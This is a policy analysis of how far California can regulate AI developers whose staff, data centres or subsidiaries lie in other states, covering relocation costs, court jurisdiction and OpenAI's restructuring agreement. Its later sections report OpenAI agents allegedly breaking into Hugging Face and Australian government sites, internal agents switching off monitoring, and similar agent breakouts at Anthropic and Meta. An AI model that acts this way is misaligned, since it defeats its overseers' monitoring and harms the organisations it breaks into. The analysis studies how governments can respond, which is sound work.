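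An AI developer could leave in the same gradual way. Suppose the hypothetical company keeps its 3,500 Bay Area employees where they are but does all its hiring in Austin. If 12% of the Bay Area staff quit each year, half of them will be gone in about five and a half years. The company wouldn't have to ask anyone to move, which makes a threat to hire elsewhere more believable than a threat to relocate. But hiring elsewhere is a poor way to escape a rule that takes effect within months, and the company would still need good researchers who wanted to live in Austin.

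### How many government employees refused to move

Private companies rarely publish how many employees refuse to relocate, but federal auditors have counted refusals at government agencies. In July 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would move most headquarters jobs at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, from Washington to Colorado and other western states. According to the Government Accountability Office's report *Bureau of Land Management*, 176 people had to move. Of these, 41 accepted and the other 135, or 77%, left their jobs.

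Some news reports gave a higher figure of 287 departures out of 328 positions, or 87%. E&E News' *Black, Asian employees hit hard by Trump's BLM HQ move* explains the difference. Of the 328 positions, 134 were vacant before the relocation and 17 were already in state offices, so nobody in Washington had to give them up.

Early promises to move also proved unreliable. In January 2020 the bureau listed 179 people who needed to relocate, and 90 of them had accepted, according to GAO. In the end, fewer than half that many moved. A developer that surveyed its staff and found half of them willing to go could see a similar drop.

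The BLM's headquarters had 121 vacancies when the government announced the move. It had 326 in March 2020 and still had 142 in May 2021, nearly two years after the announcement. Most of the staff the auditors interviewed said vacancies in key positions had delayed guidance and policy. In September 2021 the government announced it would bring the headquarters back to Washington.

Two research agencies in the Department of Agriculture had a similar experience when the department moved most of their positions from Washington to Kansas City in autumn 2019. They were the Economic Research Service, which employs mostly economists, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. About 75% of the affected employees refused to go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). The department had planned to move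 253 positions at the first agency and 294 at the second. By February 2020 the agencies had only 106 and 105 permanent staff, including those who had stayed in Washington.

GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) found that the economists published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, while the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. The economists still produced their usual number of market outlook reports, because the law required them and managers gave them priority. Staffing and output had largely recovered by September 2021, but by then 66% of the staff at one agency and 79% at the other had worked there for two years or less.

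The department had claimed that moving would save $300 million over 15 years. An association of agricultural economists replied that it would instead cost $83 million to $182 million, counting the value of research lost through resignations. Government Executive (2022) reports that auditors later found the department had left out the costs of losing experienced staff, hiring and training replacements, and getting less work done in the meantime. Those costs would make up most of *R* for an AI developer.

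A developer could probably keep a larger share of its people than the Bureau of Land Management and the Department of Agriculture did when they moved offices out of Washington. The Bureau gave staff 30 days to accept or decline, and the Department gave its staff about four months. A company could allow a year, pay bonuses and choose a city its researchers liked. It could also require staff to move to keep their unvested shares, which they would lose if they resigned. Government employees, by contrast, could often transfer to another agency in Washington and keep their pensions, and many suspected that the administration wanted them to quit.

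But AI researchers have better alternatives nearby than government economists do. A rival can offer them a similar job in the same city, often for more money, and some already own enough shares to stop working. The official counts are therefore a reasonable high estimate for a rushed and unpopular move, but they don't establish a likely figure for a well-planned one.

### Working out *R*

Suppose that 40% of the hypothetical company's 3,500 Bay Area employees refuse to move, so it has to replace 1,400 people. At $1 million each, for recruiters, signing bonuses and the months before a newcomer is fully useful, replacing them costs $1.4 billion. The disruption also delays the company's next model by three months, at an assumed cost of $0.8 billion a month, a little less than half its monthly profit. The delay adds $2.4 billion and brings *R* to $3.8 billion, or about $1.1 million for each Bay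 Area employee.

None of these inputs comes from a real developer, so it helps to vary them:

| Share of staff who refuse | People to replace | *R* with no delay | *R* with three months' delay | *R* with 13 months' delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 700 | $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 40% | 1,400 | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 77%, as at the BLM | about 2,700 | $2.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $13.1 billion |

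Delay matters more than recruitment, since one extra month costs as much as replacing 800 people. Losing staff also causes delay. A company that lost three-quarters of its researchers would have little chance of releasing its next model on time. The length of the delay also depends on who refuses to move. Losing the 20 people who know how to run the largest training runs could cause more delay than losing 500 others.

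If moving delays the company's work by about 13 months, *R* reaches $12 billion, which is the present value of losing its Californian profit (*M*) forever, at a 10% discount rate. With a three-month delay, moving costs much less than giving up Californian customers for good. The federal agencies took longer than 13 months to rebuild, but they had to follow government hiring rules and could not outbid other employers. A developer that released nothing new for 13 months would also lose customers to its rivals, so the estimate of $0.8 billion a month might be too low for a delay that long.

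The calculation leaves out some lasting costs and savings. If everyone in the new office did 15% less because the local cluster was smaller, and their work was worth at least their combined pay of $2.1 billion a year, the company would lose about $315 million a year. At the same discount rate, that loss has a present value of $3.2 billion, which would nearly double *R*. Texas has no personal income tax, so the 2,100 people who moved would save about $126 million a year at the 10% average rate assumed earlier, and the company might be able to pay them a little less. Offices and housing would also be cheaper.

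A one-time moving cost of $3.8 billion is equivalent to $380 million a year at 10%. The company would therefore obey a rule that applied only to laboratories in California as long as compliance cost less than that. Outside monitors for dangerous tests would cost $100 million a year, which is too little to justify a full move.

The savings from avoiding a rule about one kind of test might justify a small move. Suppose 150 people run those tests and the company moves only them. If 60 refuse, replacing them costs $60 million, which the company recovers in about seven months. A rule that covered all training and internal use would be much harder to escape this way.

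### The billionaire tax

The calculation assumes that the decision to move depends only on the company's interests. If the founder controls the company, his own taxes may also matter, and moving his personal residence would cost much less than $3.8 billion.

California tested this in 2026 with Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires that Newsom opposed and voters rejected. Most of the money would have paid for health care. The tax would have applied to a billionaire's whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, with lower rates for people worth less than $1.1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is worth roughly $240 billion, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. The tax on a fortune of that size would have been about $12 billion, more than three times the hypothetical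 company's *R*.

Voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, in November by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The two sides spent more than $400 million on it and two related measures, with over 90% of the money spent against the tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy* (2026). Google's co-founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, left California because of the proposal. Brin also gave $102 million to a committee he had set up to fight it, so leaving the state didn't end his political influence there.

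Google itself stayed in Mountain View. Zuckerberg let it be known before the vote that he would probably leave California if the tax passed, and Meta announced a plan for a new class of shares that would let him sell up to half his stake without losing voting control. Neither he nor Meta appears to have said that its head office would move too. Other leading AI developers also do not appear to have threatened to move their laboratories over the tax.

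Zuckerberg's departure would not have spared him this tax, which covered anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026. He could have escaped only later taxes, including any repeat of this one. The union behind Proposition 40 has promised to try again in 2028 unless the legislature finds another way to fund health care. But voters passed Proposition 42, which restricts taxes on personal assets, with 52% of the vote, according to KTVU. CalMatters notes that this could make the union's next attempt harder.

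Merely proposing the wealth tax may have cost the state money. CBS News cites a Stanford study that found that billionaires who had already left, including Brin and Page, took about $540 billion beyond the tax's reach, or 30% of the total held by California's billionaires. The study estimated that the tax would have raised about $30 billion, while its supporters estimated $100 billion. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, who supported the measure, answered that venture funding in California had risen since the union proposed it. Both claims can be true, because an investor in Florida can still fund a laboratory in San Francisco. The proposal evidently persuaded some owners to leave, but there is little sign that the companies they founded left too.

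### What a move would and would not escape

A developer that changes only its registered address escapes almost none of California's authority. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. The Court said a mail drop or the site of an annual retreat would not count. To stop being at home in California, a developer with a Delaware charter would have to move the people who run it. For Anthropic or OpenAI, that might mean moving a few dozen executives far from most of the company's researchers.

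The company would still have to follow California employment law for staff who stayed in San Francisco. If it closed a site with 75 or more employees and moved the work at least 100 miles away, it would have to give those employees 60 days' notice.

The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would continue even if OpenAI left for Texas, and OpenAI would have to explain why it had broken the commitment to stay in California that it gave the state in 2025. Moving would save little corporate tax, because California bases that tax mainly on sales in the state.

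The table compares a company that moves only its head office with one that moves everybody. Both continue to sell to Californians.

| Duty or power | Only the head office moves to Texas | Everyone moves to Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on products offered to Californians, such as SB 243 | Still apply | Still apply |
| SB 53's safety frameworks and transparency reports | Still apply | Still apply, at least for models that Californians can use |
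| SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use | Still apply | Open to challenge for models that only staff in Texas use |
| Lawsuits by Californians whom a product has harmed | Still possible | Still possible |
| Lawsuits unconnected with California | Mostly escaped, if the senior officers really move | Mostly escaped |
| Whistleblower protection and other employment law | Still covers staff who stay | Mostly escaped for new events; staff can still sue over earlier ones |
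| Ban on non-compete agreements | Still covers staff who stay | Texas courts may enforce new agreements, but California's may refuse if the employee takes a job there |
| Court orders to testify | Still reach staff who live in California | Reach only former employees and others who still live in California |
| Corporate income tax | About the same | About the same |
| Employees' state income tax | Staff who stay still pay | Escaped on new pay, but still due on part of the value of shares they earned while working in California |
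| Existing lawsuits and commitments to the state | Continue | Continue |

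## What California can reach when data centres and subsidiaries are elsewhere

A developer can keep every researcher in San Francisco and train its models at a data centre in Texas. Its engineers send instructions over the internet to chips that may belong to another company. California can give orders to the engineers and their managers, but Texas controls the data centre's permits and grid connection.

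### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, the institute whose estimates suggest that xAI's models exceed SB 53's threshold, also estimates data centre sizes from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table lists the main sites that Epoch AI connects with the five Bay Area developers. IT power is the electricity the computing hardware can draw, not counting cooling.

| Site | State | IT power in late 2026 | Owner of the chips | User |
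| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Tennessee | 946 or 1,246 MW | xAI | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate, Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, New Albany | Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Tennessee | 340 MW | xAI | Anthropic |
| Google New Albany | Ohio | 333 MW | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind |
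| Google Columbus | Ohio | 303 MW | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind |
| Google Omaha | Nebraska | 237 MW | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind |

None of these sites is in California. Fifteen of the 99 large data centres that Epoch covers are in Texas. California has older and smaller data centres, but Epoch mostly looks for sites that will reach at least 100 MW.

The figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in November, while Epoch's overview page puts it at 1,246 MW. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is unreliable.

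OpenAI and Anthropic own none of the chips in the table. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips in Abilene, and its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Amazon as the owner of those in Indiana. Anthropic also rents from a direct competitor. It agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and it shares Colossus 2 with xAI and the maker of the Cursor code editor. Google owns its chips, but Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* describes DeepMind's use of them as speculative.

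The largest sites now under construction are outside California too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second site in Texas, 20 km from the first, that should reach 1,400 MW. Meta is building an even larger one, Hyperion, in Louisiana.

### Subsidiaries in London and Dublin

Google DeepMind, a British subsidiary of Alphabet, has its headquarters in London. Alphabet is legally "at home" in California, so it can be sued there over its conduct anywhere, but that doesn't make its subsidiary at home there too. The state could sue DeepMind over models it offered to Californians. For most other matters, the state would have to sue Alphabet and ask the court to make the company use its control over the London staff.

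SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained the model, so if Google's British subsidiary did the training, the duties might fall on that subsidiary and not on Alphabet. Outsiders usually can't tell which company in a group trained a model, because staff in several countries work on it together.

Hassabis could probably ignore a Californian order while he stayed in Britain. English courts enforce some foreign judgments for money, but generally not orders to do or stop doing something. Alphabet's officers in Mountain View couldn't ignore the order as easily, and they could dismiss him or cut his team off from Google's data centres in Ohio and Nebraska.

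The Irish subsidiaries matter less to California. OpenAI, Google and Meta contract with users in the European Union through companies in Dublin, and Anthropic has an Irish company too. The Irish companies don't build the models, so if a court in San Francisco made OpenAI withdraw a model worldwide, its Irish company would have to stop offering it as well.

European regulators win much larger concessions from these companies. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X's Dublin company to court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, although neither the chips nor the researchers were in Ireland. The regulator could sue the Dublin company, and X had a large European market to protect.

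### Orders to people and orders about things

A court with power over a person can tell her what to do with her property anywhere in the world. If the property is in another state, though, the court can't seize it or transfer it to someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction in *Fall v. Eastin* (1909). A divorce court in Washington state had ordered a husband to give his wife some land in Nebraska. He didn't, so an official of the court signed a deed in his place. The justices held that Nebraska could ignore the deed because the Washington court had no power over the land. That court could, however, have punished the husband until he signed a deed himself.

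A California judge can likewise order a developer's chief executive to stop using a cluster in Abilene, Texas, but can't send a sheriff there to shut it down. A Texas judge with legal grounds could do that, even if the developer had no employees in Texas.

The Constitution requires states to respect each other's court judgments, but this would help California more in collecting money than in enforcing orders. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), a Michigan court had barred a former General Motors engineer from testifying against the company. The Supreme Court held that he could still testify in a Missouri case brought by the family of a woman killed in a crash, because the family had taken no part in the Michigan case. A data-centre owner in Texas could make a similar argument against a Californian order that it had no chance to contest.

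### Stopping a training run in Texas

Suppose a San Francisco developer is training a model in Abilene on chips owned by a cloud company in Austin. The model keeps breaking into other companies' computers during tests. California's Attorney General persuades a San Francisco judge that this violates the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he also cites in his suit against OpenAI. The judge orders the developer to stop the run.

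The order binds the developer, and also its officers and employees once they know about it. Obeying it is simple. The chief executive tells the head of training, and an engineer in San Francisco cancels the job with a typed command, so nobody in Texas has to do anything. The developer keeps its latest saved copy of the model and could resume the run if a higher court overturned the order.

The fines for refusing to comply with an injunction are small compared with the cost of a large data centre. Someone who intentionally violates an injunction under the unfair competition law owes up to $6,000 for each day the violation continues. Epoch estimates that the Abilene site cost $31.2 billion, or about $17 million a day if spread over five years. The maximum daily fine is about 0.035% of that daily cost.

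Contempt of court is more serious because a judge can punish the chief executive personally, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each contempt. To punish her, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she knew about the order, could have obeyed it and chose not to. If the order requires her to do something she still can do, the judge can jail her until she does it. An engineer who refused to cancel the job would also risk contempt, though the company could ask a colleague to cancel it.

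The developer would probably appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires someone to act, but not one that forbids something. The order to stop training would probably stay in force during the appeal, although the developer could argue that stopping requires action because somebody has to type the command. The California Supreme Court explained in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021) that an order to stop breaking the law doesn't count as an order to act merely because the defendant must abandon what it was doing. An appeal would probably suspend an order to delete the model or hire an outside monitor.

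The company's best defence might be to argue that California is regulating work done in Texas. The state would answer that people in San Francisco start, monitor and adjust the training run. The two precedents on conduct outside the state, *Sullivan v. Oracle* and the art case, don't settle where a run takes place when the staff and the chips are in different states.

The order doesn't bind the cloud company in Austin unless the company knowingly helps the developer disobey. This limit becomes a problem if the developer's executives fly to Texas and keep the run going from there. The Attorney General could then also sue the cloud company in California, but only if the claim arose from the company's business there. Otherwise he would have to ask a Texas court for help. The cloud company might also cut off the developer voluntarily, because cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend customers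 who break the law.

California could more easily stop a training run at one of the Colossus sites, because xAI owns the chips there and runs its AI business from Palo Alto. If Anthropic were renting those chips to train a model, California could sue both companies and serve court papers on their officers in the Bay Area.

### The pause in Texas

Texas can slow down an AI developer based in San Francisco without an AI law, by delaying the connection of data centres to its electricity grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres awaiting connection to the state's main grid, and a pause on new connections until the audit was complete. Companies had asked the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*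 (2026). Data centres accounted for about 90% of the power requested.

Abbott wanted to know how much power and water each project would use, what tax breaks it received and who controlled it, but he didn't say which answers would be good enough. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that the lack of a standard gave the agencies wide discretion and could let them favour some projects over others. ERCOT then said it would not let large computing sites switch on until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

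In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data centre permits. The agency resumed its reviews in mid-November, before ERCOT had published any findings. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to a Politico report cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December ERCOT had answers for 95% of the projects, but permission to publish them for only six of more than 400. Texas therefore has information about these projects that Californian officials can't easily get.

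The pause may soon become stricter. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised to block all new data centres until the legislature passes protections for residents. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) notes that the length of any freeze will depend on negotiations with lawmakers and her legal powers. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is in Texas, so a long freeze could hold back several developers at once.

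Both governors were responding to residents' complaints about electricity, water and noise, not to concerns about AI safety. Still, Texas has shown that a state can make developers wait and answer questions about their owners. A legislature worried about dangerous models could try to add safety conditions to the same approvals.

Abbott's pause affected future computing power much more than existing sites. It exempted data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (Houston Public Media, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). Epoch estimates that OpenAI's capacity in Abilene doubled to 824 MW between July and November, while the pause was in force. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to accept being cut off in an emergency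 (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). But the law is about the electricity supply, and a dangerous model probably wouldn't count as an emergency.

### How strongly a data centre ties a company to a state

In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon described how mining companies lost bargaining power over time, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company built a mine, governments competed to attract it. Once the company had spent the money, it couldn't move the mine, so the host government could demand better terms.

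A developer that dislikes Texan rules can build data centres in Ohio instead, but it can't move a finished building or its power connections. The chips can be moved, though, and they lose value within a few years. The company that would lose the most is often not the AI developer. If Texas imposed harsh conditions in Abilene, Oracle would be left with chips it couldn't fully use, while OpenAI could look for capacity elsewhere. OpenAI has already pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, according to Epoch AI.

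Host states also compete with their neighbours. xAI powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have done so to get faster approval. The *R* that a host state can exploit is therefore low before a data centre is built. After construction, it is high for the owner but often lower for a developer that rents the chips.

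### Whether chips or people are easier to control

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for regulating computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect and measure it, governments can deny access to it, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. Epoch can estimate a site's capacity from pictures of its cooling equipment, which supports the point about detection. Cutting a site's electricity would also stop a model when staff refused to obey or had lost control of it, as long as no copy was running elsewhere.

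Some of these advantages help national governments more than states. Texas can't restrict the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. It can see how much electricity a site uses, but not whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A single site can also do many jobs at once. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's chips for Anthropic were mostly running finished models for users in October 2025. If a state cut the power to stop a training run, it would cut off those users too.

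Developers can also spread their computing over several states. Albergotti's source said that Amazon's cluster for Anthropic was in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and Anthropic has since added the Memphis sites. If Indiana closed New Carlisle, Anthropic would lose three-quarters of the capacity the table lists for it, not counting its share of Colossus 2. That would hurt the company badly, but it could still move its most important run to Tennessee.

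For most purposes, people are the better point of control. Researchers know what a model is for and what its tests found, and they can stop one job while leaving the rest running. They can also explain their decisions to a court. But an order to people works only if at least one of them obeys. Control over the chips is a better last resort, but other states hold that power for the sites in the table. California's 2026 proposal for an emergency shutdown power would face the same limit.

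In response to Hinojosa's victory, Musk wrote that data centres in space looked like an attractive alternative, according to Infobae. A data centre in orbit wouldn't need to connect to the Texas grid, but people on the ground would still have to operate it.

### If the researchers spread out too

Suppose the hypothetical company keeps its senior officers in San Francisco but moves or hires researchers elsewhere, until 1,000 of its 5,000 staff work in the Bay Area, down from 3,500. A California court could still order it to stop a training run, because the officers can instruct staff everywhere.

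The state would find it much harder to learn what the company was doing. If 20 people knew about a worrying test result and were spread across the company in proportion to its staff, 14 of them would work in the Bay Area today, but only four would after the change. California could then protect fewer potential whistleblowers and order fewer witnesses to testify.

Leaving would also cost the company less. If 40% of the remaining Bay Area staff refused to move, it would have to replace 400 people instead of 1,400. At $1 million each, that part of *R* would fall from $1.4 billion to $0.4 billion, and the next model would probably be delayed less.

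Google is already partly organised like this, because many of DeepMind's researchers work in London. If other companies did the same, the governments that received the researchers would gain some of the power that California lost. But each government could question only some of the staff, and might need help from several other governments to find out how a company built and tested a single model.

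## How companies responded when California used its powers

In 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could go to court to try to stop OpenAI from reorganising to raise more money. He had this power because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities so that their assets serve the public and not private investors. The power didn't depend on where OpenAI kept its chips or employed its researchers.

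### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI said it would explore turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have owned part of the new company but lost control of it. In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025).

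In May the company gave up the most controversial part of the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with its legal obligations. The letter also mentions arguments about how far his authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. The question of which state's law applied was fair, because the nonprofit was chartered in Delaware and had its head office in San Francisco.

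Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, was also reviewing the plan. In early September, after a meeting with OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, she and Bonta wrote to the company about deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit* (Loizos, 2025) also reported the denial. The discussions therefore amounted to at most a threat to leave, which OpenAI publicly disowned.

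Bonta's power to delay OpenAI's restructuring gave him far more leverage than any AI law had. The Decoder reports that OpenAI needed the new structure to secure $19 billion of investment. OpenAI stood to lose less than that, because the investors wanted shares in return and might have accepted other terms. But even 1% of that sum is $190 million, 190 times the largest single fine under SB 53.

Leaving California would not necessarily have freed OpenAI from the state Attorney General's oversight. His office supervises out-of-state nonprofits that are "doing business or holding assets in California", according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that settled the matter. OpenAI could have moved its head office to Texas and still met that description. A hint about leaving made more sense as a reminder of the jobs and taxes the state might lose.

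### The promise to stay

OpenAI and Bonta's office made the agreement on 27 October 2025. In its first numbered term, OpenAI promises to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and put the new company's headquarters there too. The promise is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. This exception is large, because directors who wanted to leave could argue that moving served the mission.

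A later term requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of state. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. He can hire experts to review the move at the nonprofit's expense. Any dispute goes to a San Francisco court, whose authority OpenAI accepted in advance.

The memorandum gives him no express veto over a move, so the notice period mainly gives him time to prepare a lawsuit. The notice requirement would put almost no burden on OpenAI, since a company needs months to plan a new head office anyway. The headquarters promise also doesn't cover laboratories. The introduction says OpenAI will keep hiring and expanding its offices in California, but none of the numbered terms sets a minimum number of employees. OpenAI could keep its senior officers in San Francisco and put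 most of its new researchers elsewhere. Critics thought the deal was full of holes, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The introduction also mentions thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits for California, and tax revenue. These matter more to a state government than to a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Bonta evidently used some of his bargaining power to keep the company in the state. That fits the view that hosting an industry makes officials protective of it, though here the company made the promise, and in return the state only dropped its objection to the restructuring.

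The state also gained regular access to the people who run OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees twice a year. The nonprofit must also notify Bonta before any material change to the powers of its safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. SB 53 does not provide for such meetings, and Bonta could ask for them only because OpenAI had been a charity. He has no similar basis for seeking access to Anthropic or xAI, which also run their AI work from the Bay Area, because no charity controls them.

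### What Delaware obtained

Delaware has OpenAI's charter but not its head office, which makes it a useful comparison. Jennings secured nearly the same safety commitments as Bonta, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out:

- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
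- The safety committee stays with the nonprofit and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the new company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The list contains no promise about headquarters, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had none in Delaware to keep.

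Delaware and California won these safety terms because they had legal authority over the nonprofit, Delaware through the charter and California through OpenAI's business and assets. A state therefore didn't need to host OpenAI to win them, and the size of either state's market was irrelevant.

Jennings approved the restructuring too, though she had no OpenAI workforce to lose, which weakens the idea that Bonta approved it because he feared an exodus. But the two offices worked together, so their decisions weren't independent. Delaware has its own reason to please companies, since they can move their charters to Texas or Nevada, as Tesla did in 2024.

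The order of events is better evidence. OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control about four months before anyone reported that its leaders had discussed leaving the state. Public opposition probably contributed to that decision. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that people inside OpenAI saw the concession as a setback for its chief executive, Sam Altman, but thought it was needed to calm the company's opponents. But petitions alone could not have held up the investment, and they mattered because two officials could act on them.

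After the deal, Altman wrote on X that he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The state sued a year later.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office, according to IBTimes UK. On 16 November, Bonta filed his lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents allegedly took part over two and a half days.

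Bonta's unfair competition claim alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Besides the Hugging Face hack, he alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. He also cites OpenAI's admission that agents it used internally had switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

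The state's other claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs any social value of testing models unsafely.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. Those profits could far exceed the fines, which might come to only $400,000. If a court took 1% of the hypothetical company's $20 billion yearly profit, it would collect $200 million, 500 times the fines. But the state would first have to work out which profits came from unsafe testing, which earns no money directly.

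OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. It said it would keep working with Bonta's office and did not threaten to leave California.

California deserves little credit for OpenAI's earlier openness about the attack. The company disclosed it on 21 July, when SB 53 didn't require it to, and by August was publicly calling the incident a "warning shot", as Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes. Both statements came before the subpoena. OpenAI had other reasons to be open, since it had customers and investors to reassure and Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in.

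### Which parts of the case need OpenAI to be in San Francisco

Any state can object when a company misleads its residents. California has a special interest in the testing itself, because OpenAI's staff planned and supervised much of it there. If OpenAI were based in Texas and did all its testing there, each part of the case would be affected differently:

| Part of the case | Could California pursue it if OpenAI were in Texas? |
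| --- | --- |
| Subpoena to the company | Probably, if it concerned OpenAI's business in California |
| Questioning of former employees | Generally only those still living in California, unless a court elsewhere helped |
| Misleading statements about safety | Yes, if OpenAI made them to Californians |
| Break-ins at other organisations | Mainly where the agents harmed people or systems in California |
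| Public nuisance | Only if the testing harmed or endangered enough people in California |
| An order to change how OpenAI tests models | Open to challenge as regulation of work done in Texas |

Hugging Face had its headquarters in New York when the agents attacked it, and some of the other alleged targets were in Australia. Bonta might therefore have struggled to connect the break-ins to California if the developer had been based in Texas. A court can hear his case against OpenAI without that connection because the company is based in California, but the judge must still decide whether the state's laws cover what happened.

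At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when Bonta filed his case, the Associated Press reports, but over claims that ChatGPT harmed children or gave people dangerous advice. British Columbia is suing over a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases concern harm to the product's users or to those users' victims, so a government can bring them without hosting the company.

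A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued over the attack, but none of the others appears to have done so by early December. Other states have sued over a product in use, while California, OpenAI's home state, has sued over work done before release. One would expect this pattern if location gave California extra power, but it is only one case, and the other states may sue later.

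Bonta probably chose OpenAI because of the scale of the Hugging Face attack and the company's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, rather than because of its location. Anthropic and Meta are also in the Bay Area, and Bonta doesn't appear to have sued either, although both disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

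### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. Its August request narrowly defined the incidents that companies should monitor for, counting only threats to other organisations' confidential information. An agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring would not count, although the company's separate request for stronger cybersecurity might cover it.

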